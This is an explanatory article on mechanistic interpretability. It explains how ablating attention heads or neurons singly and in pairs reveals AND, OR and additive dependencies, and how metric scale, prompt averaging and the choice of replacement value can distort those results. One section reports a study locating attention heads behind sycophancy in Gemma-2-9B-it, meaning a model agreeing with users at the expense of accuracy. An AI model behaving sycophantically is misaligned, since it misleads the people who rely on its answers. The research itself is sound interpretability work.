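# Detecting AND and OR dependencies among attention heads and features in language models

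## Circuits, ablation and what AND and OR mean for model components

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does by studying how its internal parts work. In its basic experiment, which resembles a lesion study in neuroscience, researchers disable one part of the network, run the network again and measure how much worse it performs. This works well when each part contributes separately, but it can mislead when parts depend on one another. In an AND dependency, the behaviour needs all of the parts, so disabling any one of them does as much damage as disabling them all. In an OR dependency, any one part is enough, so disabling them one at a time does no damage, and an experimenter who stops there will wrongly conclude that none of them matters.

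### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all of this research concerns transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two kinds of components. Attention heads move information between token positions. For example, a head can copy information about a name early in a sentence to the end of that sentence. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer processes each position separately, using thousands of simple units called neurons.

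Attention and MLP blocks each add their output to the vector they read instead of overwriting it, so the vector at any depth is a running sum, called the residual stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the stream after layer *i* as r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i), where a is the attention output and m is the MLP output. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary entry. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model gives it of coming next.

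Later heads and MLP layers process the residual stream non-linearly, and a normalisation step rescales it before the logits are computed. The contribution of one component can therefore depend on what the others have already written to the stream. If the components' outputs were only added together, each would contribute independently and there would be no dependencies to detect.

Here, "component" means any part of a model that a researcher can intervene on separately: an attention head, an MLP layer, a neuron or a feature. A feature is a direction in the model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes) that tends to represent one concept. Researchers usually find features by training an auxiliary network, such as a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder. A circuit is a subset of components and connections that is claimed to carry out a particular behaviour.

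### The running example: indirect object identification

The best-studied circuit in a language model comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, performs one narrow task, indirect object identification (IOI). Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". They generated examples of the task from 15 sentence templates filled with random names, places and objects.

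They measured performance mainly by the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 sentences it averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that the logit difference is a natural unit because components add their outputs to the residual stream, and each addition shifts the logit difference by a roughly fixed amount. In contrast, the same increase of 2 in the logit difference can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started. One weakness of the logit difference is that it also rises when an intervention only lowers the logit of the wrong name.

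A simple way to solve the task is to find the names, remove the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues traced something close to this procedure to 26 heads and sorted them into seven groups. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero.

| Role | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | At "went", record that the word before it was "John" |
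| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", look back to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Produce the same signal by another route, using what the previous-token heads wrote |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the end of the sentence, pick up that signal and turn the name-movers away from "John" |
| Name-mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output |
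| Negative name-mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names in the same way but lower their logits |
| Backup name-mover | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | Contribute little normally; take over when the name-movers are gone |

The "S" in S-inhibition stands for the subject, John. This list includes both kinds of dependency. The S-inhibition heads have nothing to pass on unless earlier heads have detected the repeated name, which is an AND-like chain. The name-movers and their backups can do the same job, which is OR-like. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same match in general terms, pairing AND with components in series and OR with redundant components in parallel.

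### Ways of removing a component

Ablating a component means replacing its output with something uninformative and then running the rest of the model. The replacement can be zero, an average, or the component's output on another input, and the choice affects the result.

Zero ablation is the simplest method, but zero is an arbitrary value. Later components may depend on the usual average level of a head's output, so removing it can break more than the experimenter intended. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy and used mean ablation instead, which replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set of prompts. This deletes whatever varies across the set (such as which name a head is copying) and keeps whatever is constant (such as the fact that it is copying a name), so the choice of reference set matters. If they had averaged over IOI sentences, the information that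 some name occurs twice would have remained, because it is true of every IOI sentence. They averaged over "ABC" prompts, which use the same templates with three unrelated names, so no name is repeated and there is no correct answer.

The remaining option, called resample ablation or activation patching, is to take the output from one particular other prompt. It uses a clean run on a prompt that elicits the behaviour and a corrupted run on a matched prompt that does not. Researchers can put corrupted activations into the clean run to see what breaks (noising) or clean activations into the corrupted run to see what recovers (denoising). Either way, they learn only about the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that handle the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation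 locates those that handle the language.

### AND, OR and additive

In this example, a behaviour disappears when two components, A and B, are both ablated. The table shows how much of the behaviour survives in each of the four states, with A and B each intact or ablated.

| A | B | AND | OR | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| intact | intact | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ablated | intact | 0% | 100% | 40% |
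| intact | ablated | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| ablated | ablated | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the additive column, A contributes 60% of the behaviour and B 40%, and ablating both removes as much as the two separate ablations combined. In the AND column, ablating either component alone removes all of the behaviour, so the separate losses add up to 200%. In the OR column, ablating either alone removes none of it, so the losses add up to zero. Someone who ablates only one component at a time, filling in just the two middle rows, would therefore count the components' combined contribution twice in the AND case and miss it entirely in the OR case.

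Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, define the same three types for connections from several sender components to one receiver. In an AND gate the receiver works only if all senders are present, in an OR gate it works if at least one is, and in what they call an ADDER gate it works in proportion to what each sender supplies. They sorted the connections of the IOI circuit into these types by patching in both directions, then removed one or two connections into the same receiver and measured how far the model's output distribution moved. Removing two connections had about the same effect as removing one for AND gates, and a considerably larger effect for ADDER gates. For OR gates, removing one had little effect.

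Ablating real components seldom leaves performance at 0% or 100%. Performance is a matter of degree, as Heimersheim and Nanda stress, and so is dependency. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) measured all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with one of the nine heads that feed it (duplicate-token, induction and previous-token). Every pair deviated from additivity in the AND direction, but the deviations ranged from 0.004 to 0.503 logits, and the smallest are barely AND-like. OR dependencies also seem to vary in degree. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that ablating the three name-movers changed a logit difference of 2.57 by only 0.28. Ablating them together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of all the single ablations. In a perfect OR, the single ablations would have done no damage. It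 is therefore better to call a set of components more AND-like the further the damage from removing all of them falls below the sum of the separate damages, and more OR-like the further it exceeds that sum.

A dependency is also relative to a task. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) specifies a task by a distribution of prompts, a rule for which answer counts as correct, and a measure of success. Two heads that back each other up on IOI sentences may be unrelated on other tasks.

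The choice of corrupted prompt matters just as much. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by their effect under noising and again under denoising. If heads did not interact with the rest of the model, the two rankings would be the same. The rankings correlated at 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, but at only 0.509 with ABC prompts, which contain no repetition. A sentence with its names swapped still repeats a name, so the induction heads, which detect repetition, do much the same thing in both runs, and patching them changes little. Noising with swapped names therefore leaves all four induction heads out of the top 26, while noising with ABC prompts ranks one of them, head 5.5, second. An experimenter who used only swapped names would miss the AND-like chain because half of it would not show up.

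The choice of ablation method can have a similar effect. A head whose output hardly varies between prompts will look unimportant under mean ablation, which barely changes that output, but may look essential under zero ablation, which removes it.

### Faithfulness and completeness

Anyone who proposes a circuit has to show that it does the work. Faithfulness is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour. Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside their circuit and compared the average logit difference that remained, F(C), with that of the full model, F(M). The gap was 0.46 out of 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the performance. Later work usually puts the measure on a fixed scale. In the version that Arora and colleagues use, with ∅ standing for the model with everything ablated,

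faithfulness = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅)),

and a perfect circuit scores 1.

The score depends on both the circuit and the ablation method. Zhang and colleagues re-tested the 26 IOI heads and got 0.956 with mean ablation, 0.906 with "optimal" ablation (constants tuned to keep the output close to the full model's) and 0.644 with activations from individual ABC prompts. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) had already concluded from similar discrepancies that the ablation method partly determines which task the circuit has to perform.

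Even a perfect faithfulness score does not reveal OR dependencies. Wang and colleagues give the example of a toy model with two identical chains, C₁ and C₂, joined by an OR. C₁ alone performs the task perfectly, so it is perfectly faithful, but it omits C₂, which is half of the mechanism. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) argue in *Slaying the Hydra* that faithfulness measures how much performance a circuit can support, not how much the intact model depends on it, since other components may compensate for its loss.

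Completeness is meant to close that gap, and the word has two meanings in the literature. For Wang and colleagues a circuit is complete if it keeps matching the model when both suffer the same damage. For every subset K of the circuit, they require the incompleteness score

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

to be small, where C∖K is the circuit without K and M∖K the full model without K. The toy circuit C₁ fails as soon as K is C₁ itself: nothing remains of the circuit, while the model carries on with C₂.

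A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could only sample them. Random subsets and whole groups of heads gave small scores, which suggested that the circuit was complete. They then built subsets greedily, adding whichever head made the score largest at each step, and found some that reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Most of these subsets mixed heads from several groups and had no obvious interpretation.

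The later meaning of completeness requires a single experiment: remove the whole circuit from the model and see whether the behaviour collapses. Chen and colleagues adopt it on the ground that sampling too few subsets makes the older score unreliable. In Arora and colleagues' notation,

completeness = (F(M∖C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅)),

and the ideal is 0, meaning that the model without the circuit does no better than a model with everything ablated. "Kill", the measure that Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues use, is one minus this quantity, so there the ideal is 1.

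The two definitions are closely related. If K is empty, Wang and colleagues' score is just the faithfulness gap, and if K is the whole circuit, it becomes the removal test. Chen and colleagues show that each of these tests misses a different kind of omission. A circuit that includes only one member of an OR pair can still be faithful, but it fails the removal test because the missing partner keeps the behaviour going. A circuit that includes only one member of an AND pair passes the removal test, since removing that member is enough to break the behaviour, but it cannot perform the task alone. Running both tests catches both omissions in these clean cases, but only the older definition, which takes far more computation, covers the choices of K between the empty set and the whole circuit.

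The removal test also assumes that ablating everything harms the model most, which is false for the IOI circuit. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced head outputs with those from ABC prompts and found that ablating the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. These drops give a completeness of about −0.29 on the scale above, below the supposedly perfect score of 0. The heads outside the circuit help the model while the circuit is intact but push it towards the wrong name once the circuit is ablated.

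## Ablating two components separately and together

The smallest experiment that can reveal a dependency between two components, A and B, takes four runs of the model: one with both intact, one with only A ablated, one with only B ablated, and one with both ablated. A researcher who has already ablated A and B separately needs only the last run.

### The four-run test

The researcher first fixes a set of prompts, a score such as the logit difference, and a method of ablation. The runs then differ only in which components are missing:

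1. Run the intact model and record its average score.
2. Remove A alone and record the score.
3. Remove B alone and record the score.
4. Remove both and record the score.

The single effect of A is the intact score minus the score without A, and likewise for B. The joint effect is the intact score minus the score with both removed. The ablation excess is the joint effect minus the two single effects. If the score is a loss, which rises as the model gets worse, each effect is instead the ablated score minus the intact score, so that damage still counts as positive.

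In the four cases below, the model scores 4 intact and 1 with both components removed.

| Case | Without A | Without B | Single effects | Joint effect | Ablation excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 1 | 3 and 3 | 3 | −3 |
| OR | 4 | 4 | 0 and 0 | 3 | +3 |
| Additive | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 and 1.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Partial OR | 3.5 | 3 | 0.5 and 1 | 3 | +1.5 |

The joint effect is 3 in every row, so the joint run alone is no more useful than the single runs alone. The last row is closer to how real attention heads behave, since each contributes something of its own and also makes up for part of the loss when the other is ablated.

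Many papers divide the joint effect by the sum of the single effects instead of subtracting the sum. This ratio is ½ for a perfect AND between two components, 1 for an additive pair and 2 for the partial case above. It grows without limit as a pair approaches a perfect OR, where the sum is zero. The ratio is at least ½ as long as removing both components does at least as much damage as removing the more important one, because the larger single effect is at least half the sum. Several published pairs fall below ½, which means that removing the second component repaired some of the damage from removing the first.

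Testing one pair takes little compute, but testing every pair takes much more. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so ablating each head separately takes 145 runs over the prompts, including one with the model intact. Ablating every pair as well brings the total to 10,441 runs.

### The same test as a formula

Let x be 1 when A is present and 0 when it is removed, and let y do the same for B. The score in any of the four runs is then

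v = v₀ + ax + by + mxy.

Here v₀ is the score with both removed, a is what A adds to a model that lacks B, and b is what B adds to a model that lacks A. The last coefficient, m, is the interaction term: whatever the pair adds beyond a + b when both are present. Each effect follows by subtraction:

- single effect of A: (v₀ + a + b + m) − (v₀ + b) = a + m
- single effect of B: (v₀ + a + b + m) − (v₀ + a) = b + m
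- joint effect: (v₀ + a + b + m) − v₀ = a + b + m
- ablation excess: (a + b + m) − (a + m) − (b + m) = −m

So m is the ablation excess with its sign reversed. In the AND case, a and b are both 0 and m is 3, because neither component has any effect without the other. In the OR case, a and b are both 3 and m is −3, because adding the second component has no further effect once the first is present. In the partial case, a is 2, b is 2.5 and m is −1.5.

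Vaidyanathan and colleagues generalize this in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, proving that the effect of patching a set of components equals the sum of their single effects plus a "cross-interaction" for every subset of two or more. For a pair, the only cross-interaction is the ablation excess. Larger sets also have terms for triples and beyond, which need more runs.

The formula has four coefficients, so it fits any four scores exactly, and a good fit is no evidence about the mechanism. It also may not hold when components are scaled down rather than removed. In *Structure is not mechanism*, Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) report a large interaction in DNABERT-2, a transformer trained on DNA sequences instead of text. They ablated single rows of the weight matrix through which an MLP layer writes to the residual stream. Each row controls what the layer adds to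 one number in the stream's vector. Removing one row of layer 9 raised the model's loss by 0.0218, and removing another raised it by 0.0064. Removing both raised it by 2.04, about 72 times the sum of the two separate increases.

They then repeated the test with both rows scaled to half strength. With x and y set to ½, the formula predicts a quarter of the original excess, or about 0.50, but the measured excess was 0.053. The dependency is real, but it appears almost entirely when the rows are removed completely, so an experimenter who only scaled the rows down would have thought it minor.

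### Pairs that do more damage together

A and B can each be a group of components. Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, ran the test on the IOI circuit with the three name-movers as A and their eight backups as B. On one sentence template, removing the name-movers lowered the logit difference by 0.463, and removing the backups lowered it by 0.350. If the effects were additive, removing both groups would have lowered it by 0.813. It fell by 1.869, which is 2.3 times the additive prediction and exceeds it by 1.055 before rounding.

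That experiment used mean ablation. Erramilli also tried zero ablation, averaged over eight wordings of the task, and got an excess of 1.268 (95% interval 1.013 to 1.558). The agreement between the two methods matters because either one alone might create an interaction by pushing later layers into an unusual state. Gong and colleagues found a similar excess for the same eleven heads. As a control, they ablated a random set of the same size and found it roughly additive, so the excess is not just an effect of removing eleven heads at once.

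A positive excess can also come from components that are not substitutes. Erramilli repeated the test with the name-movers and the two negative name-movers, which lower the logits of names that other heads have copied. Under mean ablation, averaged over the eight wordings, removing the name-movers lowered the logit difference by 0.304, and removing the negative name-movers raised it by 2.270. If these effects were additive, removing both groups would have raised the logit difference by 1.966, but it rose by only 0.136, an excess of 1.830. In every wording and under both ablation methods, the excess was larger for this pair than for the name-movers and their backups.

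The name-movers promote the right name and the negative name-movers suppress it, so the two groups are not interchangeable. Once the name-movers are ablated, the negative name-movers have less to suppress. One of the single effects here is negative, whereas in an OR both would be small and non-negative and the joint effect would be large. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher has to report all four scores and not just the excess.

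To save compute, researchers often use gradients instead of ablating every component. A single backward pass estimates how strongly the loss would respond to a small change in each component's weights. If gradients identified the components that matter, they could also narrow down which pairs to test.

Ye (2026), in *The Gradient-Causal Gap*, checked this shortcut on models small enough to ablate thoroughly. Each model had four layers, with four attention heads and one MLP per layer, for a total of 20 components. Ye trained the models from scratch to sort or reverse lists of numbers and counted an answer as correct only if the whole list was right.

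Ye ranked the components by gradient and by the damage from ablating each one alone. For models trained to reverse a list, the two rankings had an average correlation of 0.73 over ten training runs. For sorting, the average was 0.32, and one run gave −0.11. In that run, accuracy on lists longer than those in training was 65%. It fell to 33% when Ye removed two heads with low gradients, and rose to 68.5% when Ye instead removed two with high gradients. Ye does not report the effect of removing each of these heads alone, so the results do not show whether either pair was AND-like or OR-like.

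If gradients can miss the components that do the most damage when ablated alone, they are a poor guide to which pairs to ablate together. A more accurate gradient would not solve the problem, because in the formula above, the slope of v with respect to x when B is present is a + m. This is the same as the single effect, and it is zero for a perfect OR.

### Two meanings of "redundancy"

Researchers call components redundant in two incompatible senses. In the first, which is also how engineers use the word, the model can lose either component but not both, so the effect of ablating both is larger than the sum of their separate effects. In the second, the joint effect is smaller than the sum because removing the second component adds little once the first is gone.

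In an OR dependency, either component is enough, like two keys that each open the same door. The owner can lose one key and still get in, but losing both locks the owner out, so the losses have a larger effect together than separately. In an AND dependency, both components are needed, like two keys that a safe requires together. Losing one key locks the owner out, and losing the second changes nothing. The second removal adds little here because both keys were necessary, not because one was a spare.

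The second sense fits substitutes when an experimenter adds components instead of removing them. Once the model has one substitute, adding the other gains nothing, so the joint gain is smaller than the sum of the separate gains. The formula gives an excess of +m for adding both components to a model that lacks them, and −m for removing both. A definition that works for gains therefore has the wrong sign for damage.

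"Synergy" is also used in conflicting ways. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) scores pairs of IOI heads separately for redundancy, meaning substitution, and for synergy, meaning cooperation between different roles. It covers ten heads and all 1,024 ways of keeping or ablating them. The most synergistic pair is an induction head and an S-inhibition head, the AND-like chain from the previous section, which scores 0.383 for synergy and 0.003 for redundancy. Other papers use "synergy" for a joint effect larger than the sum of the separate effects, a definition that would also include an OR.

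Shreyas, Kembhavi and Moharir (2026) use "redundancy" in the second sense in *Empirical Margin Sensitivity*, their study of six language models further trained on medical material. In each model, they searched for "anchors", MLP neurons whose specific output weights help the model prefer the right answer to a medical exam question over the strongest wrong one. They then ablated a set of attention heads alone, the anchors alone, and both together.

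| Model | Heads alone | Anchors alone | Sum | Joint effect | Ablation excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaMed-8B | 5.557 | 2.071 | 7.628 | 5.822 | −1.806 |
| BioMed-L3 | 2.871 | 0.949 | 3.820 | 3.459 | −0.360 |
| AlphaMed-7B | −0.216 | 1.829 | 1.613 | 1.385 | −0.228 |
| Meditron | −0.234 | 0.400 | 0.166 | 0.159 | −0.007 |

The other two models, MedGemma and AFM-OpenMed, had small positive excesses of 0.248 and 0.122. Shreyas and colleagues interpret only the AlphaMed-8B result, which they describe as pronounced redundancy between heads and anchors. Even that interpretation is tentative because, as they note, each figure is a single measurement without replication.

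Removing the anchors causes damage of 2.071 in the intact model, but only a further 0.265 once the heads are gone. If this result holds up, the two ablations evidently destroy something in common, which could fairly be called "overlap". The result gives no reason to think that the anchors could do the heads' work. If they could, removing the heads alone would have done little damage, but it did more than any other single removal in the table.

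An AND-like chain explains the numbers at least as well. If the anchors process information from the heads, they can contribute little once the heads are ablated. The anchors are not just backups, since ablating all 64 of them in AlphaMed-8B cut accuracy on the exam questions from 71.3% to 42.9%. Components that feed one another need a different experiment, patching in both directions.

When the joint effect is well above the sum of the single effects, and the single effects are small and not negative, the result supports the claim that single ablations understate the pair's importance and that each component partly compensates for the loss of the other. It does not establish that the two compute the same thing. A joint effect below the sum supports only the claim that the single effects overlap, so that adding them overstates the pair's importance. This second result does not justify deleting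 one component as "redundant", because the two may form an AND, in which both are needed.

### When the second removal repairs the damage

The word is more problematic in a study of sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) gave the model Gemma-2-9B-it 948 social situations, each under several personas. For a persona that agrees with people out of warmth and a wish for harmony, they set the output of selected heads to zero and measured the shift in the model's next-token probabilities as a KL divergence, which is zero when nothing changes and grows as the two distributions differ more. They tabulate six pairs, shown here with head 9 of layer 22 written as 22.9.

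| Pair | Sum of single effects | Joint effect | Joint ÷ sum | Label in the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22.9 and 22.3 | 0.018 | 0.032 | 1.74 | Synergistic |
| 26.6 and 22.9 | 0.012 | 0.018 | 1.51 | Synergistic |
| 26.6 and 22.3 | 0.011 | 0.015 | 1.43 | Synergistic |
| 22.9 and 18.5 | 0.016 | 0.004 | 0.28 | Strongly redundant |
| 22.10 and 22.11 | 0.019 | 0.004 | 0.24 | Strongly redundant |
| 22.3 and 18.5 | 0.015 | 0.002 | 0.16 | Strongly redundant |

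Jain and colleagues describe the first three heads as a cooperative circuit and heads 22.10, 22.11 and 18.5 as backups that can substitute for one another. The ablations do not support either description. If the first three heads needed one another, the joint effects would be smaller than the sums of the separate effects, but they are larger. An OR dependency would produce this pattern, but KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small shift, so it can produce the same excess without any dependency.

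The last three pairs show cancellation, which is neither redundancy nor an AND dependency. Their ratios are below ½, the minimum for an AND, whereas backups would give ratios above 1. In the study's separate table of single ablations, removing head 22.11 alone gives a divergence of 0.011. Removing 22.10 as well lowers it to 0.004, so the second ablation undoes more than half of the first one's effect. The two heads may push the output in opposite directions, so that removing both leaves it near where it started.

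Results for larger groups are even harder to interpret. Jain and colleagues removed six high-priority heads at once and found a joint effect of 0.0057 against a sum of 0.0322, a ratio of 0.18. They conclude that the heads compensate for each other almost entirely. A perfect AND among six equally important heads would give a ratio of one sixth, or 0.17, but a group whose members cancel each other could give the same ratio. With ten heads the ratio rose to 0.96, which looks additive but could equally come from a mixture of pairs with ratios above and below 1. Removing all ten had only 4.4% of the effect of zeroing a whole layer.

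The same pattern has appeared outside language models. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies a transformer that classifies jets, the sprays of particles produced in collider experiments. Ablating two of its first-layer heads separately had effects that added up to 2.244, while ablating them together had an effect of 0.732, a ratio of 0.33. The paper counts this as strong redundancy and notes that the heads are highly similar. But the ratio is again below ½, so removing both heads did less damage than removing only the more important one.

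Tzanakakis and colleagues found the most extreme case in SmolLM2-1.7B, a small language model. They tested three rows in layer 7, again from the matrix through which the MLP layer writes to the residual stream. Compared with the intact model, removing row 227 raised the loss by 698.9%, row 161 by 287.2% and row 749 by 2.2%.

| Rows removed | Sum of single effects | Joint effect | Joint ÷ sum |
|---|---|---|---|
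| 227 and 749 | 701.1% | 772.9% | 1.10 |
| 227 and 161 | 986.1% | 866.6% | 0.88 |
| 161 and 749 | 289.4% | 2.1% | 0.007 |

Removing row 161 severely damages the model, but removing row 749 as well restores its performance almost completely. A bug could easily produce this result, for instance if the code put row 161 back before measuring the effect of removing both. Tzanakakis and colleagues therefore rewrote the experiment independently, checked the intact model's loss after every restoration, and reversed the order of removal. Every value came out the same.

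Row 161 is critical only while row 749 is present. Ablating only single rows would have missed this dependency, making row 161 look critical and row 749 irrelevant. The two rows' weights point in similar directions, more so than those of any other pair among the layer's 200 largest rows. This counts against the obvious explanation, that the rows have opposing weights and normally offset each other. Tzanakakis and colleagues offer no mechanism and say that finding one would take experiments on the activations that pass through the rows.

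## When a non-additive result does not show an AND or an OR

The ablation excess depends on how a researcher scores the output, which prompts go into the average, and what replaces the ablated component. Any of these choices can create an excess for two components that do not interact, or hide the excess for two that do.

### The scale of the score

Suppose a model can give only two answers, the correct one has a logit 4 higher than the other, and two heads each contribute 2 to this margin. Removing one head leaves a margin of 2 and removing both leaves 0, so their effects on the margin are additive. The probability of the correct answer is 1/(1 + e^(−margin)), which is 0.982 with both heads, 0.881 with one and 0.5 with neither. The drops from removing each head alone add up to 0.202, but removing both lowers the probability by 0.482, so anyone who scored the heads by probability would mistake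 them for an OR.

This happens because probability flattens out near 1, so removing the first head lowers the probability a little and removing the second lowers it a lot. Probability also flattens out near 0, where the same heads look like an AND. In every row below, each head contributes exactly 2 logits.

| Score | Intact margin | Sum of single effects | Joint effect | Ablation excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
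| Logit difference | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Probability | 4 | 0.202 | 0.482 | +0.280 |
| Probability | 0 | 0.762 | 0.482 | −0.280 |
| Log-probability | 4 | 0.218 | 0.675 | +0.457 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |

Accuracy is the most misleading metric because it depends only on whether the margin is above zero. If the margin starts at 3, the model still answers correctly after losing one head but not after losing both, which looks like a perfect OR. If the margin starts at 1, losing either head makes the answer wrong, which looks like a perfect AND.

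A floor has the same effect. Suppose a model answers 85% of four-option questions correctly and falls to guessing, at 25%, when it loses either of two components. Removing both also leaves it at 25%. Each single ablation lowers accuracy by 60 points, and so does the joint ablation, as in an AND, even if the two ablations break the model in unrelated ways. A negative excess is therefore weak evidence of an AND when a single ablation already reaches the floor.

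In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) found that GPT-2 small's accuracy was at both extremes, with 0.0% on adding two numbers and 99.5% on continuing a repeated sequence of words. Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the right answer, which can still change when accuracy cannot. This works for ranking single heads, but it does not make the effects of pairs additive. In the table above, log-probability produces an even larger false excess than probability. Heimersheim and Nanda attribute this to saturation. Once the right answer is the model's top prediction, its log-probability has little room to rise, however much the model's confidence grows.

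KL divergence has a different problem because it grows roughly with the square of a small shift in the output. Two additive heads have a joint effect of twice the sum of their single effects if they shift the output equally in the same direction, and zero if they shift it equally in opposite directions. For small shifts, the ratio of joint effect to sum can therefore be anywhere from 0 to 2 for two additive heads, and from 0 to 10 for ten. All six sycophancy pairs from Jain and colleagues fall within the range for two heads. Jain and colleagues also found ratios of 1.48 and 1.27 for ten heads under two other personas and attributed them to dependencies between heads, but additive heads could produce both ratios.

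The same problem arises in psychological research. In *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, Rohrer and Arslan call an interaction "removable" if it appears or disappears with the choice of scale. Other interactions are not removable, because changing the scale can stretch or compress differences between scores but cannot turn an improvement into a loss. In the SmolLM2 example from the previous section, removing row 749 slightly harms the intact model but rescues it once row 161 is gone, so no scale can make the effects of removing the two rows additive.

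The direction of an excess can also help show whether the scale's curvature created it. *The geometry of G × E*, a study of how genes and environments interact, proves that a scale that curves upwards throughout can create false interactions in only one direction relative to the separate effects. The same argument, reversed, applies to log-probability, which curves downwards throughout when there are two possible answers. If two heads both help, this curvature can create only a positive excess, so a negative excess needs another explanation. Probability curves upwards in some places and downwards in others, so its curvature can create an excess in either direction.

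Correcting the scale does not always remove every interaction. *Detecting High-Order Epistasis in Nonlinear Genotype-Phenotype Maps* (Sailer and Harms, 2017) re-examined seven genetic datasets in which researchers had reported interactions among several mutations. Five had a non-linear scale, but significant interactions remained in all seven after correction.

*A shape-constrained regression and wild bootstrap framework for reproducible drug synergy testing* recommends analysing drug combinations on a logit scale when outcomes lie between 0 and 1, and checking the result on a second scale when the right one is uncertain. The same advice suits pairs of heads, where the logit difference should be the first scale used. The final normalisation can still make the logit difference respond nonlinearly to the heads' outputs, which matters most for backup heads.

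### Averaging over prompts

Averaging over prompts can completely hide a dependency, for example when two heads form a perfect AND on half of the prompts and a perfect OR on the other half.

| Prompts | Effect of removing A | Effect of removing B | Joint effect | Ablation excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND half | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| OR half | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| All | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom row looks additive. It would be the same if A alone produced the effect on half of the prompts and B alone produced it on the rest, with no AND or OR dependency on any prompt. Only results for individual prompts can distinguish these cases.

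Averaging cannot create an excess that no prompt has, because the excess of the averages equals the average of the excesses. But the average of ratios can differ from the ratio of averages. Miller and colleagues measured what percentage of GPT-2 small's logit difference the IOI circuit recovers. Their figures were substantially higher when they averaged per-prompt percentages than when they averaged the logit differences first. A few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the denominator is close to zero. The ratio of joint effect to summed single effects has the same weakness, especially for OR pairs, so for individual prompts it is safer to report the excess in logits.

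In the per-prompt scores, the circuit also recovered consistently more when the repeated name came first in the sentence ("John and Mary... John") than when it came second. Word order is therefore an obvious way to split IOI prompts when testing a pair.

Such variation seems normal. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, patched single connections in GPT-2 small and found that the standard deviation of an effect across prompts was often about half its mean. A wide spread, whether in a single effect or in the excess, reflects real differences between prompts rather than measurement noise, because a model with fixed weights and a fixed replacement value gives the same result every time on the same prompt. Two separate clusters, one negative and one positive, would suggest a mixture like the one in the table.

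### What replaces the component

Suppose a later component multiplies the outputs of heads A and B. Each output is 3, so the score is 9. Replacing either or both outputs with zero brings the score to 0, which gives an excess of −9 and looks like a perfect AND. Now suppose each head's average output is 2. Under mean ablation, the score falls to 6 without one head and to 4 without both. The single effects are 3 each and the joint effect is 5, so the excess is only −1. In the same model, the excess is as large as the joint effect under zero ablation but only a fifth of it under mean ablation. For a product like this, the size of the excess is the change in A times the change in B, so a more extreme replacement makes the dependency look stronger.

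Two theoretical papers examine a related discrepancy between patching a component and ablating it in weight space. Weight-space ablation edits the model's weights so that the component can no longer write some or all of its output. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) treats each component as adding a number to the logit margin. Patching then changes the margin by the difference between the component's values on two prompts, while ablation removes its whole value on one prompt.

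In Khemais's example, a component adds 1 to the margin on the first prompt and −0.5 on the second, where the total margin is −1. On the second prompt, patching in the component's value from the first raises the margin by 1.5 and flips the answer, while ablating the component raises the margin by only 0.5, which is too little to flip it. With three such components, ablating any one leaves the answer unchanged, but ablating all three flips it. The components' contributions to the margin are additive, but they look like an OR if one records only the answer.

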